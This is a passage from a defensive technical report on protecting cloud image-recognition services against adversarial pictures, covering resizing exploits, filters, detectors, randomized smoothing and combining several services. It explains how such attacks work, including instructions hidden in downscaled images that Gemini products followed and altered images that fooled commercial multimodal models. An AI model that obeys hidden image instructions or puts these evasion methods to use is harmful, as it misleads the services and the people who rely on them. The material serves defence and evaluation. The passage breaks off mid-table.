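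The copies were accurate. One scored 92.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, compared with 93.0% for the original, and it took 20 million queries to make. At Google's list prices, that many label requests in one month would cost about $22,500, and at the default rate limit they would take almost eight days. Copying a commercial service well would presumably take far more queries, because it has thousands of overlapping labels and handles much larger photographs, and the provider's terms may forbid it.

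The protection was uneven. Under ℓ2 attacks that succeeded up to 90% of the time on the undefended model, DUCD kept the success rate below 20%. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the success rate was close to 100% without a defence, and DUCD mostly lowered it by only about 10 points. The gatekeeper test is harder to interpret because it counted the pictures that passed, not the attacks that were stopped. More than 90% passed, which suggests few false alarms but is little evidence of security. All the tests used local research models, so for a cloud customer DUCD is mainly an expensive idea without evidence from a commercial service. Some denoisers instead offer a proved guarantee, provided the customer averages the service's answers over many noisy copies.

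### Pictures that change when they shrink

One kind of attack targets the resizing step instead of the classifier. Some resizing software ignores most of the original image's pixels, so an attacker who knows which pixels it uses can hide a second picture in them. For example, the full-size file might look to a person like a bicycle with faint speckles, while the shrunken version that reaches the classifier shows a motorcycle.

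Some software shrinks a block of 16 pixels to a single pixel by keeping one of them. If all 16 have the value 200 and an attacker changes the one that will be kept to 20, the large picture still looks bright but the small one is dark. Averaging the whole block would have given 189, and the hidden picture would have nearly vanished.

Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, used this method against the image services of Microsoft, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent without knowing how those services resized pictures. The attack doesn't depend on the classifier's weaknesses, so a provider could adopt a much more robust model and remain exposed. Multimodal models are also vulnerable. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits hid written instructions in large pictures, and several of Google's Gemini products followed them after shrinking the pictures.

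*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring et al., 2020) traced attacks that exploit image resizing to methods that skip pixels, and found that methods which average over the whole area resist them. With little effort, the customer can shrink each upload this way before the call, to the 640 by 480 pixels that Google and Amazon already recommend. The customer should apply any rotation flag first and show moderators the shrunken copy, not the original. Otherwise, moderators may see a different picture from the one the service classified.

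Some risk remains because the provider may shrink the picture again. An attacker who knows the customer's method could colour whole blocks of the upload so that the specks survive the averaging and mislead the provider's resizing. But the specks would be much harder to hide when the provider shrinks a picture from 640 to 224 pixels than from a phone's 4,000, because they would take up a larger share of the picture. A customer who can accept some loss of detail can make them even harder to hide by sending smaller pictures.

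### Attackers who know about the filter

Almost all the results above come from attacks that did not take the filter into account. Cha and colleagues defend testing this way by arguing that an attacker with access to the purifier must already have broken into the service, at which point adversarial examples are a secondary problem. This argument is reasonable for a secret filter inside a provider's system, but less convincing for a marketplace that uses a standard image library or a public diffusion model, because an attacker can install the same software without breaking into anything.

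In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine newly published defences and found that seven worked mainly by making gradients hard to compute, not by making the model's answers more stable. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the six used cropping, JPEG compression, fewer colour levels and similar filters, and its accuracy fell to zero.

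Rounding to 16 colour levels shows why such defences look strong. Raising a value from 120 to 121 changes nothing after rounding, so the gradient is zero and the attack appears to be blocked. But the rounded picture looks much like the original, so the attacker can run the filter normally and compute the gradient as if the filter had left the picture unchanged. This approximation is good enough to find changes that survive the filter. Against Gaussian smoothing, for example, the attack finds coarse patterns, which survive because three neighbouring changes of +8 still average +8.

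Cha and colleagues ran this kind of attack on ResNet-152. For the test, they added random noise to each picture before filtering, to make the filter harder to predict. Accuracy with Gaussian smoothing fell from 44% against the unaware attack to 8% against the aware one. Accuracy with NCIS, in its best setting, fell only from 48% to 33%. The attack took just ten steps, and Cha and colleagues do not report averaging over the random noise, which Athalye and colleagues recommend for defences of this type. A stronger attack would probably have pushed accuracy with NCIS below 33%.

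Stronger attacks have also lowered the accuracy reported for diffusion purification. DiffPure's developers reported about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with a budget of 8/255. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a better-designed attack and measured about 47%. That is still far better than no defence, and their attack had the gradients of both the purifier and the classifier. An attacker on a cloud service has only the purifier's gradients, but could use a surrogate classifier to compute a change that survives purification and hope that it transfers. Zhao and colleagues describe no attempt to adapt their attack in this way, so their 6% to 8% measures DiffPure's effect on an attacker who doesn't expect it.

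Query attacks need even less knowledge. In *Preprocessors Matter!*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) put a single filter or resizing step in front of a classifier and found that leading label-only attacks became up to seven times less effective, because they wasted queries on changes that this step erased. The researchers then used a few hundred queries to identify the step and adjusted the attacks to it. The adjusted attacks worked about as well as attacks on the model with no such step.

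Even a sevenfold increase in calls would cost an attacker of the marketplace little. The attack by Liu and colleagues that needed the fewest calls took about 20, so seven times as many would cost 14 cents at Amazon's price. The increase matters more if the attacker has to experiment through the marketplace, where 140 near-identical photographs of one bicycle are easier to notice than 20. An attacker with a practice account can avoid this by putting a copy of the suspected filter in front of the provider's service and experimenting there.

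A filter's average success rate also overstates its protection against an attacker who prepares several variants of a picture. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a defence that stopped 95% of attempts would have this problem.

A customer should count a filter as protection only after testing it against an attack designed to get past it. The tester computes the altered images on a surrogate model with the customer's actual resizing, compression and purification in place, then sends them through the whole application. Without such a test, the customer can expect the filter to stop random noise, old attack files and careless attackers. That may well cover most of the attacks the application receives, because there is little evidence of criminals using gradients to alter images.

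### Detecting altered pictures by comparing answers

Instead of trusting the filtered picture, the customer can send both versions and treat a large difference between the answers as a warning. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed this in *Feature Squeezing*. Their detector adds up the differences between the two sets of scores:

d = Σ |score before filtering − score after filtering|

One defence classifies both the original image and a filtered copy, and raises an alarm when the difference between their scores exceeds a threshold. This assumes that filtering disrupts an adversarial pattern enough to change the classifier's answer, but doesn't change the answer for an ordinary photo of, say, a bicycle. A cloud customer can calculate the difference from whatever scores the service returns, or check whether the top label has changed. Either method doubles the number of calls.

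The results of Cha and colleagues suggest that such an alarm would often be false. If the marketplace compared the first label before and after JPEG compression, it would get an alarm on 25% of ordinary photographs with Amazon's service and 40% with Google's. If it raised an alarm only when the original first label dropped out of the new top five, the rates would be 9% and 16%. Even 9% of a million monthly uploads is 90,000 alarms. These rates come from a small sample of ImageNet photographs, and a threshold on scores might do better, but a detector that looks accurate in a laboratory may be impractical with a commercial service because its label lists are long and unstable.

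An attacker can remove the fragility that the detector relies on. JPEG compression hardly weakened M-Attack-V2, so the model would have given much the same wrong description before and after compression. An attacker who knows about the comparison can also compute a change that produces the same wrong answer for both versions of the image.

Other detectors look for statistical traces in a single picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of various designs and evaded all of them, mostly by adding the detector to the attack's objective. Multimodal models are not a reliable substitute for detectors. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 found the centre of an altered picture uncertain and zoomed in on it, but still gave an answer close to the attacker's target.

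*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) explains why such failures are to be expected. Suppose a detector and classifier together always either raised an alarm or gave the right label when a photograph was changed by up to 8 levels, and never raised an alarm on an unaltered photograph. If an attacker changed a photograph by up to 4 levels, a defender could search all the pictures within 4 levels of the altered one for a picture that raises no alarm. At least one exists, because the original photograph is among them. Any picture the search found would be within 8 levels of the original, so its label would be right. The search would therefore classify every picture correctly under attacks of up to 4 levels.

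The search would take far too long to run, but it shows that a reliable detector could in principle be turned into a robust classifier, which researchers have tried to build for more than a decade with limited success. Tramèr applied this reasoning to published detectors and found that most of their claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than any known. A customer can use the same check on a vendor's product. If the vendor claims to catch nearly all attacks of up to 8 levels, including those designed against the detector, the claim implies a major advance in classification and needs correspondingly strong evidence. It is much easier to believe a vendor that claims only to catch known attack tools.

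## Repeated noisy calls and provable guarantees

Randomized smoothing comes with a provable guarantee, unlike filters, most of which do poorly against an attacker who knows about them. The customer adds strong random noise to many copies of an upload, sends every copy to the service and takes the most common answer. If the attacker's change to the picture is small enough, it provably cannot alter that answer, however much the attacker knows. But the method takes a hundred or more calls per picture, and the guarantee covers only changes far smaller than those in most published attacks on live services.

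### From one upload to a vote

An ordinary classifier mislabels very noisy pictures, so its votes would be spread across different labels. In *Black-box Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) cleaned each noisy copy before the call. Their method, which they later renamed denoised smoothing, works without access to the model.

A marketplace using it would first shrink the upload to a fixed size, make 120 copies and add different Gaussian noise to each. The strength of the noise is measured by its standard deviation, σ. With σ at 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, a typical colour value moves by about 64 levels out of 255, so the copies look extremely grainy. A denoiser, a network running on the marketplace's own machines, then removes as much noise as it can. The marketplace sends the 120 cleaned copies to the service and records the first label for each.

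The software takes the most common label among the first 20 copies as the candidate. It then counts how many of the other 100 copies received the same label, because reusing the first 20 would bias the count in the candidate's favour. If too few agree, the software abstains, and the marketplace has to judge the picture another way. The code Microsoft released with the paper follows this procedure.

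The denoiser only has to remove the random noise that the customer added, whose statistics the customer knows exactly. Because this noise is much stronger than the attacker's pattern and masks it, the denoiser does not have to find that pattern.

### Training the denoiser without the model

The simplest way to train a denoiser is to give it noisy pictures and penalise every difference between its output and the clean originals. This produces good-looking pictures, but the customer cares more about whether the service still recognises them. Salman and colleagues therefore added a second objective:

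minimise L(F(D(x + noise)), f(x))

Here D is the denoiser, f(x) is the label a classifier gives the clean image, and F gives the same classifier's probabilities for the denoised image. The loss L is small when the probabilities agree with the label. Training on this objective requires the classifier's gradients, which a cloud customer doesn't have, so the customer uses a surrogate classifier, as an attacker does in a transfer attack.

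Salman and colleagues tested this by treating ResNet-50 as the hidden model and training the denoiser on ResNet-18 or ResNet-34. The results were almost as good as with full access to ResNet-50. But these three networks are closely related, and a commercial model may differ more from any public surrogate. On CIFAR-10, one surrogate was enough if the denoiser first learned to restore pixels and then to preserve labels. A denoiser trained only to preserve labels needed more surrogates, and the researchers used 14.

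For ImageNet photographs, the first stage of training took about nine hours on four V100 graphics processors, and the second took another 36 to 42 hours. A customer can skip both by downloading the trained denoisers from *Denoised Smoothing*, the code repository of Salman, Sun and colleagues. After the second stage, the denoisers leave strange artefacts in the pictures, so moderators should look at the original upload instead of the cleaned copies.

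### How large a change the guarantee covers

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula behind the guarantee:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

R is the certified radius. Any picture at an ℓ2 distance of less than R from the upload would get the same winning label. The customer measures this distance on the picture that receives the noise, after any shrinking. pA is the share of all possible noisy copies that would get the winning label, and pB is the share that would get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The radius grows with the strength of the noise and with the winner's lead.

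The customer can't try every possible noisy copy, so it uses a cautious estimate of pA. Suppose all 100 copies come back as "bicycle". If the true share were only 0.933, a run of 100 agreements would happen about once in 1,000 attempts. The customer can therefore be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.933, which leaves at most 0.067 for any other label. These shares correspond to +1.5 and −1.5 on the bell curve:

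R = 0.125 × (1.5 + 1.5) = 0.375

If 90 of the 100 copies agree, the cautious estimate of pA falls to about 0.775 and the radius to 0.19. If fewer than 66 agree, the customer can't be confident that the label has a majority, so the software abstains. Even at 99.9% confidence, up to about 1,000 guarantees in a million photographs could be false.

The formula works because altering the picture shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions of noisy copies overlap heavily, so the winning label's share can fall only by a limited amount. Cohen and colleagues calculated the worst case, in which a change of size ‖δ‖₂ reduces the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the bicycle example, a change of size 0.25 could lower it from 93.3% to 69%, and "bicycle" would still win. A change of 0.375 could lower it to 50%, at which point "bicycle"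 is no longer guaranteed to win.

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it covers a hidden model and any resizing the provider does before classification. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

A radius of 0.375 covers a change of up to 95 levels to one colour value, or about 3 levels to each of 1,000 values. But a change of 8/255 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture has an ℓ2 size of about 12.2, some 32 times the radius. Even a one-level change to every value, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, has a size of 1.5. The 2026 transfer attacks on multimodal models mostly used budgets of 8/255 or 16/255, so an attack that uses most of such a budget is far outside the guarantee, though the vote may still defeat it.

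The proof also does not establish that the label is right. If the marketplace receives a photograph labelled "motorcycle" with a radius of 0.3, it knows that no alteration smaller than 0.3 caused that answer, but a larger alteration or an ordinary mistake by the service could have.

### From ImageNet to four commercial services

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that get the correct label with at least a given radius. The table gives Salman and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, along with accuracy on unaltered pictures.

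| Method | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing without a denoiser | 12% | 4% |
| Denoiser trained on surrogates | 56% | 31% |
| Denoiser trained on ResNet-50 itself | 60% | 33% |
| Classifier retrained on noisy pictures | 70% | 52% |

Of the three improvements, a cloud customer can use only the surrogate-trained denoiser. It raised certified accuracy from 4% to 31%, but 44% of unaltered pictures got a wrong label or none. Settings suited to a smaller radius reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures less. At a radius of 0.25, that accuracy was 69% and certified accuracy was 48%. At 1.0, certified accuracy was only 12%.

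Salman and colleagues then tried the method on the live services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. They took 100 random ImageNet photographs and estimated the radius from 100 noisy copies of each, with σ at 0.25. They treated the first label in each list as the service's answer. On all four services, both kinds of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing without one. The denoisers trained to preserve labels generally did best, although they had been trained using only ResNets. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no percentages for the individual services, but the team published the logs of the services' answers, from which the percentages can be calculated.

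These trials are the best evidence that a customer can use smoothing with a real service, but they measured less than the ImageNet experiment did. In the test script that Microsoft published, the "true" label is whatever the service answered for the clean photograph, so a service that consistently mislabelled photographs would score perfectly. With 100 copies and σ at 0.25, no photograph could have a radius above 0.375, so the trials can't show how the services would perform at the table's radius of 0.5. The researchers also calculated radii without attacking the services, so they did not test how well the vote resists the larger changes that real attacks use.

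They used only 100 copies to save money. A further test on Microsoft's service confirmed that 1,000 copies give larger radii. In *Denoised smoothing*, a blog post about the work, Salman describes the method as only a starting point.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trials on a commercial service, although the providers have changed their models since 2020. A repeat would be cheap. *Certify online Vision API* (2020), the instructions for the code, comes with the same 100 photographs and suggests 120 calls for each. Testing one denoiser on one service would therefore take 12,000 calls, which would cost about $12 at Amazon's current price.

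### Better denoisers since 2020

The biggest improvement came from diffusion models. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the specially trained denoiser with a public diffusion model and left the classifier unchanged. They certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, with 82.8% accuracy on unaltered photographs. Because neither model needed further training, a cloud customer could in principle use the same method.

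Some of the gain came from a better classifier. Carlini and colleagues used BEiT, a large vision transformer that scores 88.6% on ordinary ImageNet images. When they replaced a vision transformer with a convolutional network in their CIFAR-10 tests, certified accuracy at 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%. They used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image. They did not test a commercial service.

They ran the diffusion model for a single step, unlike the purification methods that redraw a picture over many steps and offer no proof. One step gave blurry but mostly faithful pictures, while many steps tended to add sharp details that were not in the original. Larger radii need stronger noise, which makes even a good denoiser less reliable. Certified accuracy was 29.5% at a radius of 2 and 13.1% at a radius of 3. Even the larger radius is only about a quarter of the 12.2 in the example above.

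Much of the later progress depends on access that customers lack. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser's errors produce pictures unlike those the classifier learned from. Retraining the classifier on the worst of these pictures raised certified accuracy at 0.5 from 62% to 74%, on a sample of 100 ImageNet photographs. Cloud customers cannot retrain the classifier, so they are limited to the equivalent of the 62%. That figure is below the 71.1% of Carlini and colleagues, probably because the 2025 test used a smaller version of BEiT and stronger noise.

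Other researchers have changed the noise and the denoising. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the uploaded picture to guide the diffusion model over several steps and takes a vote among several denoised versions, and it still provides a provable guarantee. It tested this method on 250 ImageNet photographs with an open classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level between pictures but still uses diffusion denoising.

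Work in 2026 has concentrated on reducing the computation that certification needs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the noisy copies with calculations on the model's output probabilities, which cuts the computation for each picture by nearly a factor of ten. Cloud services return a short list of scores that need not behave like probabilities, so a customer probably could not use this method. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes for certificates that need less computation. Their guarantees are "marginal", which in statistics normally means that they hold on average across pictures, and an average is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the picture.

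A large certified radius also does not necessarily mean good protection in practice. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer ran black-box attacks against smoothed classifiers in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022). The settings that gave high certified robustness were very different from those that stopped the attacks while keeping the classifier accurate. A customer who wants to stop query attacks should therefore choose σ by running such attacks, and treat the certified radius as a separate result.

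### The price of a larger radius

At $1 per 1,000 calls, 100 calls cost 10 cents, and the 20 calls used to select the candidate label add 2 cents. The radius grows slowly as the number of calls increases. The table shows the largest possible radius for σ = 0.25, which occurs when every copy gets the same label.

| Copies counted | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|
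| 100 | 0.375 | $0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | $1 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | $10 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | $100 |

Spending a thousand times as much increases the radius by a factor of about two and a half. Doubling σ would double the radius at no extra cost if the noisy copies still agreed, but stronger noise makes the service wrong more often.

A marketplace that receives a million photographs a month would pay about $43,000 a month at Amazon, or $122,500 at Google, to make 120 calls for each photograph, after volume discounts. At Google's default rate limit, processing a month's photographs would take 46 days. Certifying a thousand high-risk uploads a month would cost about $120 at Amazon.

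The customer can save money by voting over only ten copies and not calculating a radius. The software can abstain unless at least nine agree, which gives roughly 95% confidence that the label is the true winner. This may well make attacks harder, but it guarantees almost nothing about any particular picture, because even if all ten copies agreed, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence would be below 0.001.

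Certifying each attempt also raises the marketplace's bill when sellers experiment through it, from 2 cents to $2.40 for twenty attempts. An attacker who rehearses against the full vote in a practice account has to pay the same amount.

The delay depends on how well the service handles simultaneous requests. Going by the 2022 timing tests described earlier, 120 calls would take around 7 seconds at Google and more than two minutes at Imagga. A diffusion denoiser could take longer than the calls. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per picture for denoising and classification together on an A100, a data-centre processor. At that rate, 120 copies would take three minutes. A marketplace could hold a new listing for that long, but the delay would be too long for an application that has to answer at once.

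### Changing labels and changing models

Microsoft's code treats two labels as the same only if their text matches exactly. Suppose a service labels 50 cleaned copies of a photograph "bicycle" and 45 "bicycle wheel". Either label would put the listing in the right category, but neither has a clear majority, so the code abstains. Commercial services are prone to such splits because their labels overlap.

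The customer can avoid many of these abstentions by grouping labels before the vote. The proof holds for any classifier, so the denoiser, the service and the customer's grouping rule can be treated as one classifier whose answers are "bicycles", "motorcycles" and so on. In the example, bicycles then get 95 votes. The same approach suits moderation, where each copy can count as a vote for "weapon" if any weapon label in the list scores above a threshold, and for "no weapon" otherwise. A certified "no weapon" means that no change within the radius hid a weapon that the vote would otherwise have found. However, the noise and the denoiser may erase a small weapon from every copy.

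Grouping also makes the vote less sensitive to changes in the provider's vocabulary. If the service starts returning "bike" for some copies after an update, a vote on exact text may split. With grouping, the customer only has to add "bike" to their list.

An update to the model is more serious, because the proof applies to one fixed classifier and a certificate calculated before the update guarantees nothing about the new model. This hardly affects a marketplace that files each listing within seconds of the vote, but it matters to one that stores certificates or relies on the certified accuracy it measured before launch. The denoiser may also work less well with the new model.

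A provider can also update its model in the middle of a vote. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows for randomness in a classifier's answers, so it still holds if the provider sends a constant share of calls to each of two versions, or if a multimodal model words its answers differently each time. It does not hold if the provider switches versions partway through, because the votes then come from two different classifiers. Amazon's customers can compare the version numbers in the responses and repeat the vote if they differ. Google's label responses carry no version number, so its customers would have to detect the change by testing.

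## Comparing several models and sending doubtful images to people

If a customer repeatedly sends noisy copies of a photograph to one model, a weakness in that model can affect every answer. The customer can instead compare the model's answer with one from a second provider, or from a model on its own machines, and ask a person to decide when the answers conflict. How much this helps depends largely on how often one altered photograph fools several models.

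### How much a second model can add

Suppose attacks fool each of two services half the time. If the services' errors are independent, both fail on 25% of attacks. If the same photographs fool both, they fail together on 50%, and the second service adds nothing. A formula covers the cases in between:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent. If both rates are 50% and ρ is 0.5, both services fail on 37.5% of attacks.

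The rule for combining the answers also affects how hard the system is to fool. A majority vote needs at least three models and accepts the label that most of them return. A disagreement alarm holds the photograph whenever any answer differs, so an attacker must make every model return the same wrong answer. The table compares the two rules for three services, assuming that fooled services all give the same wrong answer.

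| Attacks that fool each service | Vote fails, independent errors | Alarm fails, independent errors | Either fails, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 34.3% | 70% |

A majority vote among independent services helps only if attacks fool each of them less than half the time. If attacks fool each service 70% of the time, the vote does worse than a single service. The attack that Jia and colleagues tested in 2026 fooled six commercial multimodal models at rates between 67% and 82%, so a vote among those models could do worse than one model alone. The alarm does better in every row with independent errors, but it also goes off whenever the models disagree about an ordinary photograph.

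### Evidence that models fail together

Commercial services share many errors even when nobody attacks them. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial services on each of eleven collections of images, text or speech. On one collection of about 15,300 faces, the services had to name the emotion shown. Microsoft's was wrong on 28% of the pictures, Google's on 34%, and that of Face++, a Chinese face recognition company, on 39%. All three were wrong on 15.2% of the pictures, four times the figure of about 3.8% expected if their errors were independent.

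Toups and colleagues had no difficulty labelling a random sample of shared failures from another collection of faces, though some of the overlap here could still come from ambiguous faces. The overlap also shrank slowly as services improved. Pictures, texts and recordings that both other services got wrong made up 27% of the errors an improving service could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. A customer therefore can't count on updates to remove the errors that its providers share.

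Attacks probably increase the overlap between models' errors, because transfer attacks are designed to find changes that work on many models. Few papers report which photographs fooled several services at once, but their success rates put limits on how many could have. If GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, at the two ends of Jia and colleagues' range of success rates, received the same altered pictures, the attack must have fooled both on at least 49.4% of them. An attack succeeded in that test if the model described the attacker's target, so the two wrong descriptions would usually have agreed, and comparing them would not have revealed the attack.

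The portrait test by Zhang and colleagues allows a similar calculation. The four models' separate failure rates imply that all four failed to name the real person in at least 57 of the 90 altered portraits. All four named the attacker's chosen person in at most 20. A vote would therefore have identified few of the real people, but the models would often have contradicted one another. The same team also altered eight photographs of historical events to look fabricated, and seven of them fooled each of six models at least once in five attempts.

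Only one of the six models gave a warning about the altered picture of an acne drug. A majority vote would have approved the drug as safe in pregnancy, while an alarm for disagreement between models would have held the picture.

The evidence on older dedicated classifiers is less clear. Goodman's attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against each of four services, but Goodman adjusted the surrogate to each service's labels, so the services may have received different pictures. If the pictures were identical, at least 60% of them fooled all four services.

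### Different words for the same photograph

Two services can both be right and still return different labels. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019), in *Losing Confidence in Quality*, sent three sets of ordinary photographs to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Depending on the set, all three services gave the same top label for only 2.7% to 4.7% of the photographs, and any two agreed on between 7% and 21%. For one picture, the top labels were "carrot", "indoor" and "spoon". An alarm that required identical top labels from all three services would have stopped at least 95% of these photographs.

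Confidence scores are also hard to compare between services. All three services gave one photograph the top label "food", with confidences of 95%, 84% and 41%. If a customer sent every result below 80% to a moderator, only the third would be reviewed.

Matching labels by meaning instead of exact wording removes part of the problem. *Comparison of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning APIs for Image Multi-Label Classification* (2019) measured precision, the share of returned labels that were correct, using both methods. In one test, matching by meaning raised Google's measured precision from 0.14 to 0.46 and Microsoft's from 0.34 to 0.50, so much of Google's apparent inaccuracy came from differences in vocabulary.

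Ohtake, Cummaudo and colleagues (2019) merged the label lists from Amazon, Google and Microsoft using WordNet, a public dictionary that links words by meaning. Their software, described in *Merging Intelligent API Responses using a Proportional Representation Approach*, groups related labels, such as "cup" and "tableware", and gives each group places in the merged list, much as an election gives seats to parties. Groups whose labels get high scores from several services receive places first. On 1,000 photographs, the method beat simpler ways of merging by 0.015 on the F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of correct labels found. WordNet covered 94% of Amazon's labels and 98% of Microsoft's but only 73% of Google's, because Google often names particular car models and dog breeds.

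Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2021), in *Efficient Online ML API Selection for Multi-Label Classification Tasks*, merged lists by taking a weighted sum of the scores. In their example, one service returns "person" at 0.8 and "car" at 0.7, and another returns "car" at 0.5 and "bike" at 0.4. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the merged scores are:

person: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
car: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56
bike: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28

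A threshold of 0.25 then removes "person", although the first service was fairly sure of it. (The paper gives 0.46 for "car", apparently a slip in the arithmetic, but the same labels survive.)

This is sensible for cataloguing photographs but risky for moderation. If one service misses a weapon in an altered photograph and another detects it, both merging methods may discard the only correct answer. For prohibited items, the marketplace should use the highest score instead of an average, so that one service's detection is enough to hold the listing.

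For most customers, the simplest approach is to translate each provider's labels into their own short list of categories, as with votes over noisy copies, and compare those. They can then set a separate threshold for each service by checking its scores against a few thousand of their own labelled photographs. If "food" at 41% from one service is correct as often as "food" at 84% from another, the two scores should count equally.

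### Accuracy and cost on ordinary photographs

Combining services can improve accuracy on ordinary images and save money. *FrugalML* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2020) first calls a cheap model, often a free one, and pays for a second service only if the first answer looks unreliable. It learns a separate confidence threshold for each label. On the FER+ face dataset, it accepted "surprise" at 0.86 but required 0.93 for "happy".

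The free model alone was enough for 55% of these faces. The system matched the 81.4% accuracy of Microsoft, the best single service, for $3.30 per 10,000 pictures instead of $10. A majority vote reached about 82% but cost $30, because it had to call every service. Learning the rules took about 3,000 labelled examples.

The 2021 successor, FrugalMCT, handles lists of labels and can merge two services' answers. Accuracy was measured as the number of labels shared by the predicted and true lists, divided by the number that appear in either. On COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, FrugalMCT scored 0.514, compared with 0.501 for a majority vote and 0.475 for Microsoft's service alone. Its budget was $6 per 10,000 images, while Microsoft charged $10 for the same number.

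*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) is a larger collection of commercial services' answers, and it also shows that price is a poor guide to accuracy. The table gives accuracy at naming emotions in 2022 and prices per 10,000 pictures.

| Set of faces | Microsoft, $10 | Google, $15 | Face++, $5 | Free open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FER+ | 84.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% | 77% |
| RAFDB | 71.7% | 65.7% | 61.2% | 60% |
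| EXPW | 72.8% | 65.2% | 62.2% | 56% |
| AFNET | 72.3% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 64% |

None of this shows that a combination of services resists attack. The main experiments in both Frugal papers used ordinary photographs, on which one service is often right when another is wrong. An attacker can look for photographs that all the services get wrong.

FrugalML saves money by skipping the second model when the first is confident, but an altered image can make the first model confidently wrong, as happened with the two detectors of explicit images that Zhang and colleagues tested. A customer worried about attacks should therefore decide when to call a second model based on the harm a mistake could do, and also call it for some images chosen at random. Labelling a million photographs a month with both Amazon and Google costs about $2,500 at list prices, so some customers could check every image with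 both.

### Combined defences and attackers who know about them

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. They attacked three combinations, with knowledge of each defence and full access to the models. They succeeded on every image in sets of about 100 small images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

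One combination was the feature-squeezing detector with two filters. On the digit images, evading it took changes 23% larger than evading the stronger filter alone, but on CIFAR-10 it took smaller changes.

Another combination used a general classifier and specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. The attack had to make the general classifier and every relevant specialist output the same chosen wrong digit. The changes needed were 81% larger than for a single classifier, but people could still read the digits.

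The last combination used three separately designed detectors and raised an alarm if any of them flagged the image. The ℓ2 size of the change an attacker needed to make rose by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18. On a CIFAR-10 picture, even the larger change is equivalent to changing each colour value by less than one level out of 255.

He and colleagues also found that pictures designed to evade either of two detectors evaded a third more than 90% of the time, while pictures designed for the third evaded the other two only about a fifth of the time. Adding the third detector to the others would therefore have helped little, even though its design was quite different. Customers can't tell from product descriptions how far models share weaknesses, so they need to test every model with the same altered pictures.

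*ATHENA* (2020) responds to this problem by combining many more defences. It trains each classifier on a differently transformed copy of the training data, then combines the classifiers' answers, for example by majority vote. It argues that two or three transformations are unlikely to work against every kind of attack. A cloud customer can't retrain the provider's model this way, but could train its own.

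These experiments are old, used small images, and gave the attacker gradients that no outsider has for a commercial service. Nobody appears to have published a test of several commercial vision services combined against an attacker who knew about the combination. The closest evidence is the recent transfer results, which are discouraging because those attacks fooled several commercial models without being designed for any particular pair.

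Query attacks would cost slightly more against two services than against one. Twenty attempts on both Amazon and Google cost 5 cents instead of 2, though fooling both may take more than twenty. The customer gains more if the attacker doesn't know what the second model is, because an attacker who practises on an account with the first provider can then test pictures against only part of the check.

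An adversarially trained network is a promising second model, because transferred images fooled such networks less often than ordinary convolutional networks in laboratory tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Public versions exist, so the customer needn't train one from scratch. Adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes on ordinary photographs, so they suit a narrow check, such as whether a photograph labelled as a bicycle could plausibly show one. An attacker who guesses which public model the customer uses can add it to the surrogates, but must then find a change that also fools this more resistant model.

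### How many false alarms reach the reviewers

Suppose the marketplace receives a million photographs a month and 0.1% of them are attacks. Its alarm flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the ordinary photographs.

| | Photographs | Sent to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
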